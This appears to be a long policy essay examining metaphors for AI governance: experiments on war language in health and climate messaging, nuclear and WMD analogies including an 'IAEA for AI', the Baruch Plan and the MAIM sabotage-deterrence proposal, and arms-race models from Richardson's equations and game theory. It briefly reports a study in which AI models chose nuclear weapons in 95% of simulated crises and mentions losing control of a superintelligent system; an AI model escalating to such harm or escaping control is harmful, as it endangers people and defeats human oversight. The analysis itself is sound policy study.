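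Niamh O'Dowd, a researcher at the University of Oslo, showed about 500 people environmental campaigns built on images of either war or sea life, then asked for their thoughts on climate change. Those who had seen the war campaigns used more war language in their answers, and some applied it to their own feelings, for instance calling themselves "defenceless". O'Dowd added that nobody yet knows whether this makes people more willing to act. Flusberg and Thibodeau (2023), in *Why is Mother Earth on Life Support?*, warned more generally that there are few large, replicable experiments on environmental metaphors.

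### Weapons and the neglect of restraint

Even if war language makes a danger feel urgent, it may steer people towards some remedies and away from others. The best evidence comes from cancer. Much cancer prevention consists of *not* doing things, such as smoking, drinking alcohol or eating much red meat. This fits a war story badly, because fighting starts when prevention has already failed and holding back isn't fighting. Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist who has studied the metaphor with David Hauser, described the resulting attitude to USC Dornsife: "you bring out the big weapons. You don't eat salad."

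Hauser and Schwarz tested the idea in three experiments for *The war on prevention* (2014). People read health messages about cancer that were identical except for a few words. The enemy version changed five key words in a paragraph, Hauser told Cancer Today, for example by calling cancer cells "hostile" or describing an "enemy uprising". In the first experiment, habits of self-restraint came to mind less readily for people who read the enemy version. In the other two, people who read it were less inclined to limit risky behaviour. They were no more inclined to watch for symptoms or seek treatment, though a fighting spirit might be expected to encourage both. Hauser acknowledged that the studies were small.

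In a further test in the third experiment, self-restraint became more appealing when the message described it as a way of fighting the enemy. The problem may therefore be that the metaphor and the remedy don't match, which a writer can fix.

That would also explain why the climate experiment seems to contradict the cancer ones. Saving energy is a form of restraint too, but the climate article had already presented it as combat, and people who read about a war were more willing to do it than people who read about a race. Vaccination also fits the pattern, because a vaccine prevents disease but is easy to imagine as a weapon. *The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2019) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to get a flu vaccine when the health information called the virus a beast, a riot, an army or a weed.

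Civilians in real wars do go without petrol, rubber and sugar, sometimes for years, but this helps supply the army or frees up ships. Giving up salty food doesn't supply anyone, so it has no place in the war story unless the writer makes one for it.

### Victory and defeat

Promising victory also implies a hard fight that someone may lose. Hauser and Schwarz examined these implications in four online experiments with a total of 971 Americans, most of whom did not have cancer. In two, participants read about Susan, a school bus driver whose doctor would either "treat her cancer" or "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two, they read about Joe, who faced either a "battle" or a "journey".

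In all four experiments, people who read the battle version expected the treatment to be harder, although the difference was statistically significant in only two. The average effect across the experiments was 0.23 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.35. This is small, but about twice the average for political metaphors. The wording did not change how much control people thought Susan had over her recovery, or how much effort they expected from her.

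The third experiment also measured fatalism, the belief that people get cancer if they are meant to, whatever they do. On a five-point scale, readers of the battle version averaged 2.53 and readers of the journey version 2.24. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so even the battle readers tended to reject fatalism. The experiment had no plain version, so the journey version may have lowered fatalism instead of the battle version raising it. More people also left the survey before this question in the battle group (19%) than in the journey group (11%). Hauser and Schwarz doubted that this affected the result, but with 200 people answering, the uneven dropout is another reason for caution.

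The last experiment tested whether battle metaphors have a benefit. Soldiers keep watch, so people who think of cancer as an enemy might be quicker to see a doctor about a suspicious lump. The experiment did not find this. By a strict measure, 33% of people who read the battle metaphor said they would respond in ways that lead to delay, compared with 30% of those who read the journey metaphor.

Military language may do more good for people who are already ill or committed. Hauser and Schwarz cite a trial in which young patients followed their treatment more closely after playing a video game about battling cancer, and research on patients who took pride in being fighters. Other patients felt defeated by the same language. Schwarz also told USC Today that battle metaphors seem to persuade people to donate to cancer research. Giving money is easy to picture as part of a fight.

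### Sacrifice, emergency powers and the fronts

COVID-19 let researchers test the most political implications of the war metaphor. Leaders who declared war on the virus and critics of that language both assumed it would influence what citizens accepted. The leaders wanted citizens to accept restrictions, while the critics feared they would accept too much, including authoritarian government and hostility towards anyone who looked like a threat.

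Panzeri and colleagues tested the critics' fear in Italy in June 2020, just after the country had reopened. They gave 202 people six short texts about problems such as false news, contact-tracing apps and the distribution of a future vaccine. About half read versions with four to six war expressions in each text, and the rest read plain versions. After each text, participants picked three of six options. For false news, the options included suspending some liberties temporarily or always protecting them, and letting the government decide alone or requiring a debate in parliament.

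People who read the war versions scored an average of 3.37 out of a possible 18 for warlike choices, and people who read the plain versions averaged 3.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people in either group wanted much of the warlike responses that the critics feared.

The overall result masked a political difference. Among people who read the war versions, those further to the right chose more warlike options, but political position made no clear difference among those who read the plain versions. Panzeri and colleagues concluded that a metaphor persuades people whose beliefs already suit it. The political pattern was the reverse in the crime experiments, where the beast metaphor moved Democrats and independents but not Republicans. The finding about war metaphors is tentative because the researchers tested ten personal characteristics as possible explanations, which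 makes a chance result more likely, and because more than half of the participants were university students.

*It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!* (Schnepf and Christmann, 2022) compared military words with "struggle", which is about as negative but not military, in Germany and the United States. In the first experiment, in April 2020, 174 Americans read a mock newspaper article about the pandemic and answered questions. Calling the pandemic a "battle" did not make people more afraid, more supportive of curfews or compulsory masks, or more aggressive towards an imagined rule-breaker. People who read "struggle" were more likely to support social distancing. Republicans who read "battle" also thought the virus was spreading more slowly, giving an average rating of 77 out of 100, compared with 88 among Republicans who read "struggle".

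Two larger experiments in July used "war" instead of "battle". Among 476 Germans, average support for restrictions was 6.85 out of 9 after "war" and 6.60 after "struggle", which is not a reliable difference. Among 430 Americans, it was 6.85 after "war" and 7.43 after "struggle", which is a reliable difference. The war wording drew more support when the article told a doctor's personal story in Germany, but not in the United States.

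Schnepf and Christmann suggested that "war" makes people look to the government and "struggle" makes them look to themselves. In two follow-up surveys, people did associate war more with the military, penalties and bans than with masks or concern for the elderly. But the explanation doesn't fit the American result very well. Curfews are a government measure, so if "war" turns people's attention to the government, it should have increased support for them.

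Because "struggle" is not a neutral word, these experiments cannot show whether "war" reduced support for restrictions or "struggle" increased it. Also, by the summer of 2020, people had been hearing the virus described as an enemy for months. Hauser and Schwarz point out that a metaphor already active in people's minds will have no visible effect when an experimenter uses it again. The null results are therefore little evidence about the effect of the first speeches in March, when the comparison was new.

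The effects of describing hospitals as "fronts" or "trenches" remain almost untested. Critics of "trenches" argued that the word makes shortages seem excusable by suggesting that hospitals should expect casualties as armies do. One of the six Italian texts was about doctors and nurses who lacked protective equipment, but Panzeri and colleagues compared total scores across all six texts, which cannot show whether readers had become more tolerant of that shortage.

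### From disease and climate to AI

A 2018 review of research on war metaphors, by the psychologists who ran the 2017 climate study, concluded that such metaphors get attention and convey urgency, but that whether they help or harm depends on the circumstances, as Panzeri and colleagues summarise it. Later work supports this. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites studies that link the image of illness as war to a more favourable view of patients, but also to fatalism and depression. The evidence does not support recommending or condemning war language for every cause.

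Two of the findings might carry over to AI. First, an article about an "AI war" could make readers feel more urgency than one about an "AI race", as happened with climate change. But the climate article treated climate change as the enemy, and the COVID-19 articles did the same with the virus. In Alexandr Wang's advertisement, the enemy is China and AI is the means of winning. Readers might therefore feel more urgency about beating China, while their concern about the harms of AI could stay the same or fall.

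An older experiment on trade is closer to Wang's case because the opponents were other countries. Schnepf and Christmann report that people who read about international trade as a "war" supported tariffs more than people who read about it as a "two-way street". This is consistent with war language increasing support for measures against a rival, but "two-way street" suggests that both sides benefit, so that phrase may have produced much of the difference by reducing support for tariffs.

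The other finding that might carry over is the neglect of restraint. Many proposals for making AI safer involve a developer holding back, for example by delaying a release or leaving out a dangerous capability. When AI development is described as a war with China, holding back looks like refusing to fight. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are also a kind of restraint, but they fit the war description because they weaken the enemy. If the cancer results apply to AI, war language would make restraint by developers less attractive without making chip limits less attractive too.

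There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to AI. People in the cancer experiments answered questions about their own food, drink and habits, whereas a voter who supports limits on AI companies gives up very little personally. A speaker can also make AI the enemy, so that limiting it counts as fighting. The experiment that described restraint as combat suggests that support for limits could then rise. None of the studies of climate, cancer or COVID-19 mentioned AI, so they cannot show which of these effects would occur. To test this directly, researchers would have to vary the enemy as well as the metaphor, naming China in some articles and AI in others, and then ask every reader about the same limits on developers.

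## Comparing AI to nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction

Comparisons with nuclear weapons usually present AI itself as the danger. Many are analogies rather than metaphors, because the people who draw them specify which part of AI corresponds to which part of the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works address four problems: how to control a transformative technology in its first years, how rival powers can avoid disaster, which international institutions and treaties to create, and how a country should regulate safety at home.

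The review left out works that discuss the comparison without drawing a recommendation from a nuclear case. It is a good guide to how scholars use the comparison, but not to how many experts think the comparison is useless.

### Matching the parts

Most AI proposals based on the nuclear comparison depend on at least one of the parallels in this table. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

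| Nuclear weapons | AI | Policy the match suggests | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) | Advanced chips | Track chips and restrict their sale | Chips give off no radiation and have many civilian uses |
| The bomb | The most capable models | Ban or tightly limit building them | A bomb has one main use, a model thousands |
| Proliferation | The spread of model weights | Guard weights like military secrets | Anyone can copy a file |
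| Inspection of nuclear sites | Monitoring of data centres | Make owners declare large sites and admit inspectors | Inspectors can count machines more easily than they can tell what the machines are computing |
| Deterrence | Threats against AI projects | Warn rivals which projects will provoke sabotage | Nuclear retaliation answers an attack, while sabotage comes before one |

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest when it likens chips to uranium. A country can't build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, which is hard to make, so inspectors can concentrate on that one ingredient. The largest AI models depend on advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues developed this approach in 2024 and, Hatz reports, argued that it gives governments a way to control AI that they cannot get through data or algorithms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by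 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, also proposed treating chips much like enriched uranium. Wang had bought the "AI war" advertisement six weeks earlier.

Sastry and colleagues also pointed out where the comparison fails. Hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium, and a leak of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel, because a thief can copy weights any number of times, unlike a bomb. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls can delay the making of a dangerous model but do much less once its weights have leaked.

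Thresholds are also harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which developers report training runs larger than any yet carried out, which at the time meant more than 10²⁶ calculations, and submit them to independent testing. The amount of plutonium in a bomb is a fairly stable guide to danger, but the number of calculations becomes less reliable as developers find ways to get more out of each one, so a fixed limit would let through more capable models every year.

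The comparison between nuclear bombs and AI models is weak because the same model may draft letters, write software and explain how to make a pathogen. A government can't ban it for the last use without losing the others. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, called it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that treaties can count and cap. It said both the White House's and China's AI strategies of July 2025 made this error. That criticism doesn't seem to fit the White House strategy, which is mostly about building AI faster, but it does apply to proposals to limit the number or size of models.

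The works in Hatz's review acknowledge most of these problems. They repeatedly mention four differences: AI is software rather than physical material, private companies develop it, it has uses across the economy, and no AI event has alarmed governments the way the bombing of Hiroshima did. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without being close, because scholars also use it as a source of concepts, warnings and bolder options.

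Stafford and colleagues borrowed the idea of the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and combined it with the economics of patent races. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Toby Ord drew a warning from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite extreme security. He concluded that nobody should put off AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority, so a similar proposal for computing power is at least conceivable.

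Hatz is right that scholars can learn from a poor match, for example by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But if similarities and differences both count in favour of the comparison, almost nothing can count against it. The benefits also go to people who work through the details, and a listener who hears only that AI is like nuclear weapons doesn't learn where the comparison fails.

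### An "IAEA for AI"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from it to weapons. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI suggested a similar body for the most advanced AI. The idea came back in September 2026, when AI was expected to dominate a week of United Nations meetings. A candidate for UN secretary-general proposed a version of it, as Digital Journal reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A few days later, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new international body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the body would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. The United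 States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

IAEA inspectors can measure a country's nuclear material and compare the results with what the country declared. An AI agency could do something similar with chips and data centres, but it would also have to judge what models can do, and a model's abilities can change after training. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that such an agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

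Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz describes, was more hopeful. After examining the successes and failures of nuclear verification, Baker argued that verification could be manageable for AI if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance. This seems plausible for very large training runs, which need huge data centres, but less plausible for stolen weights or small models.

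Other objections concern the IAEA itself. It can find violations but has little power to stop them. It reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The agency also took years to set up, while AI models change greatly within a single year. It was created twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which gave most of its inspections their legal basis, took effect only in 1970.

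For these reasons, many of the works in Hatz's review argue against copying the IAEA directly. They propose combining some of its features with those of bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics, or predict several overlapping organisations.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The OPCW may be a better model for AI than a nuclear agency. It inspects private chemical plants whose products have many peaceful uses, so it already deals with two of the four differences that critics of the nuclear comparison raise. But its inspectors look for physical substances, and they can't sample a model's abilities in the same way.

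Critics also say, correctly, that an AI agency lacks the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima, but that agreement did not bring nuclear weapons under international control.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to give an international authority control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected the plan.

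Researchers at the think tank RAND concluded that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Hatz reports the lesson they drew for AI, that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. An agreement to stop training larger models would do this if it took effect while American companies were ahead. So would a club of rich countries that shared advanced chips among themselves and denied them to everyone else.

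The leading side can also suspect the one that is behind. NIPP, an American think tank, argued that China is behind in AI models and hardware and would therefore gain from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. In 1946, it was the follower that suspected the leader's proposed limits were a trick. Both cases suggest that an agreement must offer something to each side, whoever proposes it.

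The RAND team contrasted the plan with the NPT, which was more successful. By the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The team doubted that the major powers would reach a comparable agreement on AI before they agree on what stability would mean.

One failed plan is weak evidence, however, and historians can explain it in several ways. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a 2021 study that Hatz cites, blamed growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Better terms might have worked if the terms were the main problem, but not if Stalin was determined to have a bomb regardless. In that case, the lesson about locked-in leads is less important than it looks. Zaidi and Dafoe also warned about learning from a single case.

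They also drew a more encouraging lesson from the years 1944 to 1951, when the bomb made people take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including the idea that the United States should give up its nuclear monopoly. A crisis over AI could create a similar opportunity, and advocates would need to have a plan ready.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most direct borrowing from nuclear strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeds.

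The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist. Other states couldn't rely on its promises, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project. They would also be able to, because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, security at most AI companies is weak, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A government that understood this would expect sabotage and might not try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed an escalation ladder from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

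In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, checked the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI agreed that states will act if a rival tries to build superintelligence. But deterrence needs a red line that the other side can recognise and observers can monitor. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI replied that automation increases gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Foreign spies would also have to judge abilities that even the developers find hard to predict. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, which would solve this problem, but a state can't make that threat convincing until it can see what its rival is doing.

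MIRI also doubted that sabotage would stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from a saved copy. In tabletop exercises where teams played the United States and China, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to deter its rival has to threaten something worse, which brings the two closer to war.

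RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) found a flaw in the incentives. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it has little reason to give in. Under MAD, by contrast, a country that refrained from attacking kept its cities.

Other critics focused on stability. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum essay, argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, but warns that it risks military escalation and would slow AI progress without halting it permanently. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left.

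Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argued that states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make the conflict less chaotic. They also argued that red lines don't have to be exact, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. They answered the RAND objection by tying the threat of sabotage to especially risky methods, such as fully automated research, so that a country could avoid sabotage by choosing a slower method instead of giving up AI altogether.

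That answers the objection about incentives well, but it makes the red line more important, because rivals would have to distinguish fully automated research from research with a great deal of automated help. MIRI's objection about monitoring therefore remains the more serious. MIRI proposed moving the line back to something visible, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This would be easier to monitor but would also delay useful AI.

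Hendrycks and Khoja's reply also changes the nuclear comparison. Several critics had assessed MAIM by comparing it with MAD, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had asked whether retaliation would be reliable and whether victims would know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor knowledge of the attacker, because it works by preemption. They described the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

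Preemption has a less reassuring record than MAD, which many people credit with preventing nuclear war. In 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, possibly in part over nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. One war doesn't prove that preemption always escalates, and Iran is much weaker than the United States or China. But MAIM depends on preemption, so readers who accept it because MAD kept the peace are relying on the wrong precedent.

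Other strategists take a different lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to withstand a crisis. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. These proposals try to make countries less vulnerable, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Both approaches have nuclear precedents. The superpowers limited missile defences, which left their cities exposed, but they also hid missiles in submarines so that no first strike could destroy them all. A government can't decide from this history alone which approach to copy for AI.

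### What the label "WMD" adds

A speaker can call AI a "weapon of mass destruction" without mentioning chips, model weights or inspections, but the label still carries some unstated assumptions. The most powerful is that decent countries don't use such weapons.

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) measured this taboo among 1,046 American adults. Participants imagined that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia and that the United States might bomb an enemy weapons factory. They then chose one attack from each of ten pairs. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

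The number of deaths mattered most, but the kind of weapon mattered even when deaths and the chance of success were the same. People most favoured cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. Even when a nuclear attack was more likely to succeed than the alternative, 76% chose the alternative. Americans seem to put chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a separate class. The gaps in approval between these three and conventional or cyber weapons were medium to large (d above 0.5), while those between nuclear weapons and the other two were small (d of 0.12 and 0.14).

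Earlier surveys found a weaker nuclear taboo, and some found that people preferred a nuclear attack if it worked better. Allison and colleagues suggest that their participants were less willing to accept nuclear weapons partly because they had more alternatives.

The experiment tested named weapons, not the label "WMD", and did not mention AI, so it can't show that calling AI a WMD would transfer the taboo. One result suggests the transfer may be difficult. Cyber weapons, which are software like AI, were the only kind that people preferred to conventional weapons. The taboo is also against use, and a taboo on all use of AI would make no sense to the hundreds of millions of people who use it every week. A taboo could attach more easily to a particular act, such as asking a model to design a pathogen.

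The label also suggests a single catastrophic event like Hiroshima. Films have linked AI to nuclear war for decades, and headlines do the same. In February 2026, the *New York Post* reported that "bloodthirsty" AI models were more prone than people to start a nuclear war, after a King's College London study in which models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. AI Frontiers argues that this picture distracts from more realistic dangers. No leader is likely to give a machine control of nuclear weapons, but AI can make rivals feel less secure, mislead them about each other's strength and help build missiles that leave leaders less time to decide. If this is right, the image of one terrible decision by a machine is misleading even about military AI.

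Another assumption behind the comparison is that governments should own the technology and keep it secret. In 2024, a US government commission proposed an AI programme in the style of the Manhattan Project. The WMD comparison can therefore be used to support a national crash programme as easily as a treaty. But nuclear history offers little support for relying on secrecy. Before the Second World War, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. Hatz notes Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can also damage decisions inside organisations and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

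### Slow harms and the case for a separate category

Someone who thinks of AI mainly as a weapon of mass destruction could easily conclude that a country with strict controls on the largest models has dealt with the problem. That conclusion overlooks discrimination, fraud and job losses, which are less conspicuous than an explosion. For example, a hiring program that marks down older applicants may harm thousands of people through rejections that each seem unremarkable. It may also run on a small model far below any limit on computing power, so inspectors looking for dangerous training runs would never examine it.

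This is an inference from what the comparison leaves out, and people can worry about both kinds of harm. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for limits on AI, lists mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics. But red lines suit some of these dangers better than others. A government can forbid an AI system from helping to make a virus, but it would have trouble deciding how much unemployment crosses the line.

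A comparison with accidents covers more of these harms. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures are to be expected in complex, tightly connected systems. In the worse futures that RAND's report describes, AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains, information systems or labour markets. The remedy is to prepare for disruption and recover from it, which doesn't require deciding whether AI is a weapon.

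Defenders of the WMD comparison can reply that catastrophic harm needs its own category because societies can't learn from it in the usual way. Courts and regulators can compensate victims of discrimination or fraud and then improve the rules. Most victims of an engineered pandemic could not be compensated, and after human extinction nobody would be left to improve the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues considered WMD a better comparison than electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology. Countries learned to make electricity safe partly through accidents, most of which killed only a few people. Defenders can also point out that treaties on nuclear weapons haven't stopped governments from passing laws against fraud.

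The reply is a good argument for special rules, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole is a WMD. Those rules could cover only particular abilities, such as helping to make pathogens or carry out major cyberattacks, while employment law would cover hiring programs.

### Bombs and reactors

Part of the confusion comes from the word "nuclear", which covers both weapons and power stations even though they lead to quite different policies. Policy on bombs mainly concerns who may have one, while policy on reactors mainly concerns how safe a plant must be before an operator may switch it on. Private companies run many reactors, and regulators accept some risk in return for electricity.

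The newest group of works in Hatz's review draws on reactors, along with aviation, medicines and finance. Several recommend a single regulator with technical expertise and the power to examine an AI system throughout its development and use. Wasil and colleagues would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance. Nuclear operators do this with a safety case, a documented argument that a plant is safe enough. Under such a requirement, a company that couldn't show that its model was safe enough wouldn't get a licence to release it, even if nobody had proved the model dangerous.

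The idea of incident reporting for AI also comes from nuclear reactors and aviation, where operators report near-misses as well as accidents so that others can correct a fault before it kills anyone. Alejandro Ortega recommended that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. Reports could also cover harms such as fraud, which inspections designed for weapons would miss. Proposals for AI insurance and liability also draw on the example of reactors.

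The reactor comparison has its own weaknesses. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor much better than anyone understands the inner workings of a large AI model, so a safety case for a model would rest on weaker evidence. Regulators can shut down a reactor, but they can't recall every copy of a model whose weights are public. Opponents of regulation can also use the comparison, since many blame strict licensing for making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build.

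The statement by the 21 countries draws on both reactor regulation and nuclear weapons control without separating them. Mandatory tests before release, outside experts and shared incident reports resemble the rules for reactors. An international body that verifies compliance and convenes states when AI crosses a threshold is closer to the control of nuclear weapons. A government could adopt the first set of measures on its own, but the second would depend on countries that did not sign.

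## Whether AI competition is an arms race

People who speak of an AI arms race usually have in mind the United States and China, neither of which signed the statement by the 21 countries. Scholars of war define "arms race" fairly strictly, and AI competition fits only part of the definition.

James Lewis of the think tank CEPA traces the popularity of the phrase "arms race" to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build battleships. The phrase came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. In each case, observers could judge who was ahead by counting ships, bombs or missiles.

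In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter test for an arms race. Military spending has to grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at the same time, because of the rivalry between them and not domestic pressure. The countries also need closely linked foreign policies and roughly comparable strength. Wallace put ordinary growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no AI arms race.

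### When a race runs away

Lewis Richardson, an English scientist who studied the causes of the world wars, had already put the idea into two equations:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are two countries' levels of arms, often measured by spending, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's level changes. The first country adds arms in response to its rival's (ay), cuts back because its own are expensive (−mx), and arms out of a constant hostility whatever the rival does (g). The second equation describes the rival in the same way. So a and b measure how strongly the countries react to each other's arms, and m and n measure how strongly expense restrains them.

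Spending settles at a steady level if mn is greater than ab, because restraint then outweighs mutual reaction, and it keeps growing if ab is greater than mn. Suppose x and y are in billions of dollars a year, both countries have a reaction of 1 and a restraint of 2, and hostility adds 10. When each spends 10, fear of the rival and hostility each push spending up by 10 and cost pulls it down by 20, so spending doesn't change. With a reaction of 1.5, spending settles at 20. With a reaction of 2.5, ab is 6.25 and mn is only 4, so no level of spending can satisfy both countries, and each rise provokes a larger one.

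If hostility doubles from 10 to 20 in the first case, spending still settles, but at twice the level. Angry speeches that only add to a constant dislike would therefore make a rivalry more expensive without making spending grow without limit. For that to happen, the speeches would have to make each country respond more strongly to what the other builds.

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied countries that react late because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time. They found that a long enough delay makes spending unstable even when restraint outweighs reaction. For the first example above, their formula gives a limit of about half a year, beyond which spending swings more and more widely instead of settling. They conclude that past such a threshold "peace is impossible",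 but this goes further than their mathematics, which describes levels of arms, not decisions to fight.

Applying Richardson's model to AI requires knowing why spending is growing. If American and Chinese investment each rise because the other does, a and b are large. If companies in both countries are investing because they expect to make money, the totals might climb just as steeply without any arms race. Distinguishing these explanations would take years of comparable figures, and Scharre points out that AI systems are much harder to count than ships or missiles.

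### Two games with different advice

Game theory simplifies the problem further by giving each country only two choices: develop AI carefully, accepting delays for safety, or race. The table shows two such games, with higher numbers for better results.

| Game | Both careful | One races alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each | Race, whatever the rival does |
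| Stag hunt | 4 each | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each | Be careful if the rival is at least 50% likely to be careful |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival is careful gets 4 points by racing and 3 by being careful. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is always one point better, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

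The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both sides do best when both are careful, and the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful yields an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing yields an average of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal when p is one half.

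The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ mainly in whether winning alone is better than a shared, careful success. The term "arms race" suggests that winning alone is better, so it tends to make people think of the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic problems, classifies races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas. In its example about autonomous weapons, each country's best outcome is to speed up while the other keeps to an agreed limit. But the benchmark classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and a developer deciding how long to test a new model faces both problems at once.

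Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack before the project succeeded. Losing control of the system would be catastrophic, because it could by definition defeat any army. Even a system that obeyed would give a handful of people decisive power over their own country. A government that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected someone else to.

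This argument is convincing to a government that accepts all three dangers. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control, and trusts itself not to abuse the result, will see winning alone as the best outcome, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement about which game governments are playing is largely a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

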